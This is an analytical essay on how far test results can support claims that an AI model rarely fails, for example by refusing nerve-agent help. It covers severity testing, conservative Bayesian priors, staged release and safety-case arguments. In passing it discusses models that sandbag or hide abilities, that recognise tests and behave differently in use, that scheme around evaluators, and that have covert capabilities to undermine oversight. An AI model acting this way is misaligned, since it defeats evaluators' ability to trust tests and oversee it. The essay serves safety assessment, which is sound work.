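In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) gives a different account of what makes a passed test good evidence. She requires that the data agree with the claim and that the test would, with high probability, have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed. In the earlier example, the claim passes the strong test with a severity of 0.95 and the weak one with only 0.10. Severity does not depend on the evaluator's prior credence, because it measures how well the claim has been tested, not how probable it is.

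For a claim that a failure rate is below some limit, Mayo calculates severity using a system exactly at the limit, since worse systems would be even more likely to fail. After a run with no failures, severity is the probability that such a system would have failed at least once, so it is closely related to the test's power. The table gives the severity for several claims after 3,000 trials with no failures.

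| Claim about the failure rate | Severity |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 95% |
| Below 0.05% | 78% |
| Below 0.01% | 26% |
| Below one in a million | 0.3% |

The same result is good evidence for the claim in the top row and almost none for the one in the bottom row.

A likelihood ratio can give a very different impression, because it depends on which alternative the evaluator chooses. The 3,000 clean trials are about 12 trillion times as probable at a failure rate of one in a million as at 1%. If the alternative is instead one in 100,000, which is still ten times the limit in the nerve-agent claim, the ratio is only 1.03. A developer who published only the larger ratio would seem to have overwhelming evidence for a claim that the trials had hardly tested. In an earlier post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo objects to comparative methods because the better of two poorly supported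 hypotheses is still poorly supported.

This is a strong objection to comparing two convenient hypotheses, but an evaluator can avoid it by averaging over all the failure rates a dangerous system might have. She then needs a credence for each rate, which severity does not require. Mayo accepts that the objection applies to such two-hypothesis comparisons and not to Bayesian reasoning in general.

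The two approaches also disagree about whether an evaluator's plans affect how strongly a result supports the claim. In the earlier example, there was one failure in 4,742 trials and the limit was 0.1%. If the evaluator had planned that many trials, the claim would pass with a severity of 95%. If she had planned 2,995 and continued only because of the failure, the severity would be 92.4%, because a system at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing under that procedure. The likelihood ratio between any two fixed failure rates is the same in both cases.

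People who rely on likelihood ratios think the evaluator's intentions should not affect the strength of the evidence, because the model's responses are the same whatever the evaluator intended. Mayo replies that those intentions affect how easily the whole procedure would have passed an unsafe model. Regulators have good reason to care about this, because developers often decide when to stop testing and which results to report.

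The disagreement is smaller when the evaluator fixes the two failure rates being compared in advance. In the optional stopping example, the gambler's running total is a likelihood ratio between two such rates, and it limits the chance of wrongly passing a system however long the test continues. Mayo acknowledges such guarantees but notes that they fail if someone chooses the hypotheses after seeing the data.

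### The weight of evidence

Neither severity nor the likelihood ratio captures the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the balance and the weight of evidence. The balance is how far the favourable evidence outweighs the unfavourable, and it determines the probability of a claim. The weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. Keynes compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose mixture is unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but that figure rests on more evidence when the mixture is known.

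Suppose the evaluator's initial credence of 80% rests only on a short description of how the developer trained the model. The model passes the strong test, which raises her credence to about 99%. She then learns of an unfavourable result that is 19.8 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one. The two likelihood ratios cancel, so her credence returns to 80%. The balance of her evidence is the same as at the start, but its weight has increased because she now has much more of it.

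Passing the weak test still gives the safety claim some support, although by Mayo's standard it is barely evidence. A pass gives no support only if the test is irrelevant, for example because safe and dangerous models are equally likely to pass it.

The weight may matter when the evaluator decides what to do next. If her 80% rests on very little evidence, another test could easily change it, and running one before an irreversible release seems wise. After months of varied testing, one more result would probably change it less. Keynes thought that when people know little, the best course is often to find out more, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop. He was also not sure that weight had much practical importance.

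He also gave no general way to measure it. Two bodies of evidence for the same claim can clearly be ranked by weight when one includes everything in the other and more. If a developer has 3,000 simulated conversations and a critic has 300 hours of attacks by experts, there may be no way to say whose evidence has more weight.

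## Adding prior belief

The evaluator in the last example needed some basis for starting from a credence of 80%. When a claim allows very few failures, the starting credence can matter more than the tests.

To apply Bayes' rule to a failure rate, she divides her credence among all the values p could have. After n clean trials, she multiplies her credence in each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of a clean run at that rate, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Rates far above 1/n lose almost all their credence, but the test barely distinguishes between rates far below 1/n. After 10,000 clean trials, her view of whether p is one in a million or one in a billion still depends almost entirely on what she thought beforehand.

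### What a uniform prior implies

A common way to avoid choosing a prior is to treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this uniform prior, the probability that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the answer is about one half, so a clean test gives only even odds of another clean run of the same length. If an evaluator runs 10,000 clean trials and users then hold a million relevant conversations, the chance that none of those conversations fails is about 1%.

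The uniform prior also nearly reproduces the rule of three. Reaching 95% credence that p is at most 0.1% takes 2,994 clean trials, one fewer than 95% confidence requires.

The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. Before any testing, it implies a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half of relevant requests, and only a one-in-a-million chance that the system meets the limit in the nerve-agent claim. Someone else could also claim to start from ignorance, but spread her credence evenly over powers of ten in the failure rate, from one in a billion to 1. She would begin with a credence of one third that the system meets that limit.

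### Why testing alone falls short

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this reasoning to software whose failure could kill people, measuring testing in hours. With a similarly uninformative prior, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance that the next billion would also be failure-free.

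They also worked out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to draw a strong conclusion from a short test. In one example, she sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has even odds of running for a million more. She had already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test changed her view very little.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to run one copy for more than a million years before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

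Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by its filter's also assumes independence, but a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too.

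Butler and Finelli calculated that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run them quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing falls to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. This exception partly applies to language models, because an evaluator can run many conversations at once. If users hold a million relevant conversations a year, she would need 19 million clean trials for the uniform prior to give a 95% chance of a clean year. A large developer could generate that many but might not be able to judge them all.

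In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades and thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment works and whether the judge recognises failures. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

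### Starting from one stated credence

If a safety claim must depend so heavily on prior belief, an evaluator should not assume more than she can defend. A complete prior assigns a credence to every range of failure rates, and few people have grounds for all of those numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few of them. The evaluator then reports the least favourable posterior from all the priors consistent with her stated beliefs.

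*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Some seem to have reasoned that, since they were fairly confident of that figure, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues found that this is rarely safe without test results. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000 must still allow about a 1% chance of failure on the next demand, because if she is wrong, the system might always fail. After 50 demands without a failure, that worst-case chance falls to about 0.06%.

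Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended the method to claims that a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose an evaluator has a credence of θ that p is at most one in a million (call this ε), and wants to know how sure she can be, after n clean trials, that p is at most one in 10,000 (call this b). The least favourable prior has three features:

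- All of θ sits at exactly ε. Among the rates up to ε, this is the one that makes a clean run least likely, so the good systems get as little credit as possible.
- The remaining 1 − θ sits just above b, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of passing.
- Nothing lies between ε and b, because any credence there would count in the claim's favour.

By Bayes' rule, the worst-case credence that p is at most b is then

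θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of clean trials she needs.

| Prior credence that p is at most one in a million | Clean trials for 95% credence that p is at most one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,550 |

The rule of three requires about 30,000 trials regardless of prior belief, and a prior credence of 50% in the safety claim leaves that number almost unchanged. A prior credence of 90% cuts it by three quarters, but only because the test then has to reduce the evaluator's doubt from 10% to 5%. An evaluator who started at 95% would not need a test.

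Her stated belief also limits what she can conclude. Suppose she is 90% sure of the nerve-agent claim, that p is at most one in a million, and states nothing else. In the worst case, p is either exactly one in a million or just above it, and a clean run is almost equally likely either way. Her worst-case credence in the claim therefore stays at 90% however many clean trials she runs. To raise it, she needs a belief about a stricter limit. If she is 90% sure that p is at most one in 100 million, about 755,000 clean trials will raise her worst-case credence in the nerve-agent claim to 95%.

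An ordinary smooth prior can assume more than its shape suggests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) revisited the reactor tests. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are needed for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate and let the rest of the prior vary, the number needed rose to about 47,000. They also warn that the least favourable prior depends on the question, so an evaluator cannot use the prior that is worst for a limit on p to predict the chance of a year without failures.

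### Road tests of automated vehicles

Zhao and colleagues developed their version of the method for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. With the conservative method, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million, so a weak prior can make the conservative method more demanding than the classical one.

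The 90% figure has some basis, because a car can have a separate safety system that does little except stop it, and engineers can check something that simple by conventional methods. Few language models have an equivalent. An exception is a customer-service product that can only return one of 500 prewritten replies, since someone can read them all and confirm that none would help anyone with a nerve agent. No such check exists for a filter that has to recognise dangerous chemistry in any wording.

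After one failure, the least favourable prior can put all of θ at a failure rate of zero. A failure is impossible at that rate, so observing one leaves a worst-case credence of zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by having the assessor also state the lowest rate she considers possible, since even a perfect driving system can have a tyre burst. If our evaluator starts at 90% and sets that floor at one in a billion, a single failure raises the number of trials she needs from about 7,550 to about 122,600. With a lower floor, she would need more.

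### The probability of perfection

Some programs are simple enough that they may contain no faults, so an assessor can put some credence on p being exactly zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue that much of what engineers do to avoid and remove bugs provides evidence about whether a program is free of faults, but little evidence about whether a faulty one fails once in 10,000 demands or once in a million.

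A prior belief that the system may never fail can greatly raise the predicted chance of a long run without failures. With the uniform prior, 10,000 clean trials gave a 1% chance of a million clean uses. If an evaluator instead starts out 50% sure that the system never fails, the chance is at least 51.6%, whatever she believes about the failure rate of an imperfect system, and nearly all of that comes from her initial 50%.

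A language model that samples its answers is almost never perfect in this sense, but credence in a tiny failure rate works just as well in practice. A system that fails once in a trillion relevant conversations has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a million of them. That credence is difficult to justify, however. Bishop and colleagues contrast an expert who thinks there is a chance that the designers of a very simple system made no mistakes with one who knows that a system is too complex to be correct but is reasonably confident that its failure rate is extremely small. They point out that these beliefs are very different in kind and need very different evidence. Developers of language models are usually in the second expert's position.

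### When a long clean run becomes suspicious

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also let the assessor be unsure about independence. In the worst case, all the trials share one outcome, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. Something similar could happen with a language model if the judge misses every failure or the model recognises every trial as a test.

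The evaluator who is 90% sure that p is at most one in a million might also have a 5% credence that outcomes cluster. By Salako and Zhao's method, her worst-case credence that p is at most one in 10,000 then peaks at about 94.5% after about 46,000 clean trials, before falling to 87% after a million and 47% after 3 million. A system that fails once in a million trials has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure, so a faulty test is the better explanation for a clean record that long.

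That decline depends on the method placing all of her 90% at exactly one in a million. If the 90% is instead a credence that the system never fails, a long run without failures is no surprise, and her worst-case credence levels off at 94.7%. It never reaches 95% because more trials of the same kind cannot remove the doubt about the trials themselves, so she would do better to spend the money on checking the judge.

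### What could justify the starting credence

There seems to be no established method for choosing θ for a language model. Work on other software suggests what to look for, but also that each source may provide little.

**Earlier versions.** If a developer's previous models all met the limit, the next one may too. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product of a development method as a trial with an unknown chance of success. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next product succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give the 90% in the table. But the developer would have to know that all eight models had failure rates below one in a million, which would take millions of trials or very closely monitored use for each model. The new model would also have to be similar to the old ones in relevant ways, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has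 a convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software.

A developer might argue that its safety training reliably produces models that refuse. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of similar claims about software development methods in 1993, because software engineering had a history of confident claims backed by little evidence. In 2011 they complained that the industry still wasn't collecting that evidence, such as how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false. Safety training for language models is newer and changes with almost every release, so there is probably even less evidence for its reliability.

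**Lack of the underlying capability.** A model that does not know how to make a nerve agent cannot be talked into explaining it. This is probably the best reason for a high θ, since it also covers users who attack the safeguards. Evaluators can even use it to estimate failure rates they cannot measure from ones they can. If usable instructions require ten correct steps, and the model gets each one right a fifth of the time, it will get all ten right about once in 10 million attempts. This again assumes independence, and a model that has memorised one good document may get all ten right together. A model may also have hidden abilities, as the sandbagging contest showed, so evaluators should try to elicit the capability with further training before concluding that it is missing. The argument also gets weaker as models learn more chemistry.

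**Inspection of internals.** Evaluators can look for signs of deception or dangerous knowledge in a model's activations. How much a clean inspection should raise θ depends on how often it would clear a dangerous model. Hardly anyone has suitable models for measuring that rate when failures are as rare as one in a million.

Whatever the source of the prior belief, the evaluator must not count the same evidence twice. If 10,000 clean refusals persuaded her to set θ at 90%, she can't use those refusals again to raise it to 95%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend using formal procedures to elicit such judgments from experts, as American nuclear regulators have done, and recalculating the result for every value that remains defensible. If the experts cannot choose between 50% and 90%, the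 evaluator should report the required number of trials as a range, from 7,550 to 29,700.

### Carrying evidence over to an update

Developers often update language models, and after each update an assessor has to decide whether trials of the old version still count. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) base the answer on how strongly the assessor believes that the new version is no worse than the old one.

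If she is certain of this, every clean trial of the old version counts as a clean trial of the new one. Certainty is reasonable for a few kinds of change. For example, a new filter that can only replace a response with a fixed refusal cannot create new failures, as long as users keep asking the same things. Retraining can create new failures, so it does not justify the same certainty.

Smaller doubts still require a surprising amount of testing. In the car example, the old version had driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. With 99% credence that the new version is no worse, the company must drive another 19 million. With 80% credence, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. By the same formula, our evaluator, whose old model passed 7,550 trials, needs about 2,060 trials of the new model at 99% credence and about 19,300 at 80%.

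The last figure looks absurdly high, since she has more evidence than when she started. It is high because she has stated a 90% credence in the old model's safety but none directly in the new model's, which she knows only by comparison. If her reasons for the 90% apply equally to the new model, she can ignore the old trials and run 7,550 new ones. Otherwise, she needs the larger number because she knows so little about the update.

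### Staged release

A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a model to a few people and widening access as long as nothing goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this for automated vehicles called "confidence bootstrapping," which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed. Each stage of safe driving supports a prediction about the next stage, and the company limits the size of the fleet to contain the risk while it has little evidence.

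The prior strongly affects how fast a developer can expand. Suppose the developer wants at least a 95% chance that each stage will be clean. With the uniform prior, each stage (m) can add only about 5% to all previous use (n), because m can be at most about n/19. Going from 10,000 clean conversations to a million would take about 90 stages. With a 90% credence that the model effectively never fails, the developer could double total use at every stage and still have at least a 97% chance of each stage being clean.

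Staging lets the developer stop after the first failure instead of the hundredth, but it does not make the model safer. The chance that all 90 stages are clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 90 times, or about 1%, the same as for a single large release. Stopping early helps a lot if failures are visible and one of them is tolerable. Neither condition clearly holds for help with a nerve agent, because a user who gets that help won't report it and the first failure may be the one that does serious harm. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. A developer that begins with trusted customers learns little about attackers, who may wait for the public release.

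### What the records leave out

The value of evidence from real use depends on the quality of the records. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in an automated car, which can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They asked what happens if the log records a failure but not which kind.

Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after just one it can matter a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who takes the type into account needs about a thousand times as many clean decisions to regain her 95% credence as one who ignores it. In another, the assessor who takes it into account can never regain that credence. Her stated beliefs allowed that a good monitor might never make that particular mistake, so on the least favourable reading of them, a single such mistake shows that the monitor is not a good one.

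An assessor with a vague log may therefore think she is being conservative when she is far too optimistic. Developers who stage a release should record how each failure happened, for instance whether the model failed in response to a plain question or a fictional framing. Even with a complete log, Salako and Muhammad's results require that somebody can label each outcome correctly, and they hold only between significant updates to the software or its surroundings unless the assessor models the change explicitly.

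### Probabilities without a track record

Some critics would reject θ altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a forecaster needs either a suitable reference class or a well-supported theory to justify a probability, and that forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither. Such forecasts rest on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that have never happened. Much the same objection applies to a 90% credence that a new model fails at most once in a million conversations.

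When engineers raised an older form of this objection, that attaching probabilities to design faults was infeasible, Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. The engineers wanted better working practices instead of probabilities, but saying that one practice gives better assurance than another already implies something about how likely accidents are. If the calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence before release, people are better off knowing that.

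This is a good reply to someone who wants to abandon probability, but it does not show that any particular θ is right. One way to reduce the problem is for the developer to build a partial track record by stating credences about more common failures before testing for them. If it gives 90% to each of 50 such claims, about 45 should be true. A good record would be only a weak reason to trust the developer's judgment about rare failures, since people who judge common events well may have no special insight into rare ones.

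The other way is to leave θ to the reader and calculate how high a starting credence the claim requires. A reader who was at least 88% sure beforehand that p is at most one in a million should, after 10,000 clean trials, be at least 95% sure that p is at most one in 10,000. After 50,000 clean trials, a starting credence of 12% is enough. The developer can publish these thresholds without defending a prior, and a critic can see how many more trials she would need to be persuaded. This works because p is a rate that more trials can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems largely right for the probability that a release leads to a chemical attack, since nobody can run trials of that.

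## Building and checking the whole argument

Evaluators can test how a model responds, but they cannot run trials of a chemical attack or a ruinous cyberattack. A developer who makes a claim about such harms therefore has to argue from the test results to the harm, and a safety case puts that argument in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the scope describes the system and its setting, the evidence includes the test results, and the arguments link the evidence to the conclusion that the system meets the objectives.

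A developer can publish good test results and show that it followed its own safety policy without explaining why either makes harm unlikely. A safety case must include that explanation, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them. The safety objective may be far too strict for any test to verify. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which a system is too dangerous if it has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

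Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars. Critics argue that the documents can create false assurance, because a good case is very hard to write and a bad one is hard to spot. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### From a hacking test to a claim about harm

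Goemans and colleagues have published a template for an inability argument, a kind of safety case that tries to show that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even without safeguards. The template's top-level claim is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the template and uses parts of it to study how sure anyone could be of such a claim.

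The template splits the top-level claim into two parts, that the model would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The argument is built on results such as the model scoring no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. Getting from that score to the claim about conventional attacks takes several steps, roughly as follows.

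| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| The model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | Test records |
| It would do no better on other tasks of the same kind | Statistics |
| Attackers could not get much more out of the model than the evaluators did | Experiments and judgment |
| The tasks cover the skills that real attacks require | Expert judgment |
| A model at this level would not help attackers enough to matter | Expert judgment, perhaps with trials on people |
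| The remaining risk is acceptable | A value judgment |

Statistics can justify only the inference from the tested tasks to similar ones. For example, if the model solved none of 30 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks it could solve would be 9.5%. That bound applies to the model with the tools and instructions the evaluators gave it.

Attackers may have better tools than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark for exploiting a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first scored only 5%. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it scored 71% in a single attempt and 100% over several attempts. No reasonable confidence interval around the first score would have included the second. Barnett and Thiergart conclude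 that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't set an upper limit on its abilities.

They make a partial exception for misuse, because evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. A developer has some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but loses them if someone steals the weights. A hostile state may also have more expertise than the evaluators. Attackers' tools improve after release, so Buhl and colleagues' illustration allows for a year of improvement in tools and prompts, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

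The argument about new kinds of attack uses even less statistics, because nobody can write test tasks for attacks nobody has imagined. The template relies on monitoring after release instead. In Barrett and colleagues' invented example, the developer claims that it would discover any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It also claims that no such attack would cause more than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no new type of attack has done so before. This brings back the reference class problem, since past attackers did not have the model.

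### Defeaters

Barrett and colleagues assess the argument with Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds a case that states the assumptions behind every step. In the invented example, staff have one day to detect an attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven days only if they start each task as soon as they finish the last, so the developer makes that assumption a separate claim that someone can challenge.

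Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. A defeater can cast doubt on the claim itself, the quality of the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, attackers have sometimes exploited flaws for long periods without anyone noticing, which is evidence against the claim that staff will detect every new attack within a day. The evidence is weaker if a judge misses some failures. The inference from a successful shutdown rehearsal to a successful real shutdown is open to doubt because executives may hesitate when shutting the model down would cost money. Evaluation awareness also casts doubt on an inference, because the model may have passed every test and still behave differently in use.

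Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level one. The developer has to refute it, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk and accept it as a residual doubt. Accepting it can be circular. If the doubt is that monitoring staff might miss a new kind of attack, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe, but it introduced monitoring because it could not estimate that risk. Barrett and colleagues offer no real solution, but they suggest putting more weight on society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

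The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that other staff and then outsiders try to find flaws in it. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in that review attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

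### Seven steps at 99.3%

Assurance 2.0 also has two rules for combining the probabilities of individual steps. If an argument needs n claims to be true, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the product rule gives

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

and the sum-of-doubts rule gives

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

These probabilities are credences, so an evaluator can't simply enter 95% for a test that produced a 95% confidence bound.

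Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the seven-day shutdown claim, which depends on seven components. With invented probabilities, including 60% for detecting every new attack within a day, the product rule gave about 20%. The sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. They also calculated that to be 95% sure of the whole claim, someone would have to be about 99.3% sure of each component. This figure is correct under both rules, since the product rule requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%, and the sum-of-doubts rule requires 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29%.

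| Probability of each of seven steps | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

Someone who is justifiably 99.3% sure of each of many claims will be wrong on one in 140 of them. That is a high standard for a claim like "executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day". These seven components are also only a small part of the case. If the full argument had 70 components, each would need a probability of about 99.93%.

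The product rule assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one of several claims is false can never exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, so the sum-of-doubts figure is a lower limit on the whole argument's probability however the steps are related. The upper limit is the probability of the least certain step. With seven steps at 95% each, the whole argument has a probability of at least 65% and at most 95%.

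The probability is near the upper limit if the doubts have a common cause. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) discusses an example. In August 2026, Anthropic based its assessment of misalignment partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Multiplying separate probabilities for all these claims would count the same doubt many times.

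Dependence can also make the product rule too optimistic. For example, if monitoring and shutdown compete for the same staff, success at one may make failure at the other more likely. When each step has a 99.3% chance of success, this hardly matters, because the product is 95.2% and the chance that every step succeeds is at least 95.1% under any form of dependence.

Both rules can also be too pessimistic, because they treat the conclusion as false whenever a step fails. If staff took two days to detect an attack but only three to revise the safety case, they could still shut the model down within seven days. The 20% is therefore closer to the probability that the argument works as written than to the probability that its conclusion is true. A more thorough argument also gets a lower total, because every extra claim reduces it, even if the author has only made a hidden assumption explicit.

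Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the results by hand to correct for this, but the adjustments are subjective. They give the absolute numbers little significance and recommend using them to compare arguments or find weak steps. Practitioners seem to be even more sceptical. Researchers interviewed 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases, and 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively while one viewed them positively.

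### Several arguments for one claim

A developer can reach high confidence more easily with several separate arguments for the same claim, because the claim stands if any one of them is sound. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. If each of the two had seven steps, each step would need a probability of only about 96.4% for an overall 95%, compared with 99.3% for a single seven-step argument.

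Shared doubts are more damaging here. If half of the 20% doubt about each argument comes from a judge that both rely on, the chance that at least one argument is sound falls to 89%. If all of the doubt is shared, the second argument adds nothing, and the chance stays at 80%. For the nerve-agent claim, evidence that the model lacks the chemical knowledge would therefore probably add more than another set of refusals marked by the same judge.

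### Language models as a panel of estimators

All these calculations need a probability for each step, and it is often unclear where to get one. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in an adapted version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates until the standard deviation fell below ten percentage points, for at most five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

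The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They found that its probabilities were better calibrated than the website's, meaning closer to how often the events happened. But the panel tended to avoid extreme probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, if 40% of the events happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

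The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold. It gave 67% to the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and 19% to the concern that models scheme to get around the evaluators' additional training. The other six estimates were all between 62% and 73%, even though those defeaters ranged from biased evaluators to undisclosed attacks. This suggests that the panel could not distinguish well between them.

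When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts. However, getting similar answers each time doesn't show that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and presumably make many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The researchers also chose the temperature setting, which affects how much the copies disagree.

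The forecasting test was also far too small to justify a figure like 99.3%. If the panel gave that probability to 100 claims, fewer than one should turn out false on average. But even if only 98% of such claims were true, there would still be about a 40% chance of finding at most one false claim in 100. The panel's probabilities therefore can't support a demanding safety claim, but the panel may be useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first, which is one way Barrett and colleagues use it.

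### Doubt about the argument itself

Even with a good probability for every listed step, the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has listed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that for very unlikely disasters this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

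A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, this is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the assessment's figure.

The same formula works for a failure rate. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a system fails in one relevant conversation per million, but there is a 1% chance that her argument is flawed, in which case the rate is one in a thousand. The probability that the next relevant conversation is a failure, in units of one in a million, is

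0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99,

or about 11 in a million. More than 90% of this comes from the possible flaw. If she ran many more trials and cut her estimate to one in 10 million, the total would fall only to about 10.1 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut it to about 6.

Doubt about the argument has the greatest effect on claims that a deployment will probably contain no failures. Over a million relevant conversations, it raises the expected number of failures from 1 to 11, but it raises the chance of at least one failure only from 63.2% to 63.6%, because even the safer system would probably fail at least once. Over 1,000 conversations, it raises that chance from 0.1% to 0.7%.

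The weak point is that someone has to estimate both the 1% and the one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues base the chance of a flaw on how often journals retract scientific papers. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Ord and colleagues admit that it is even harder to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed.

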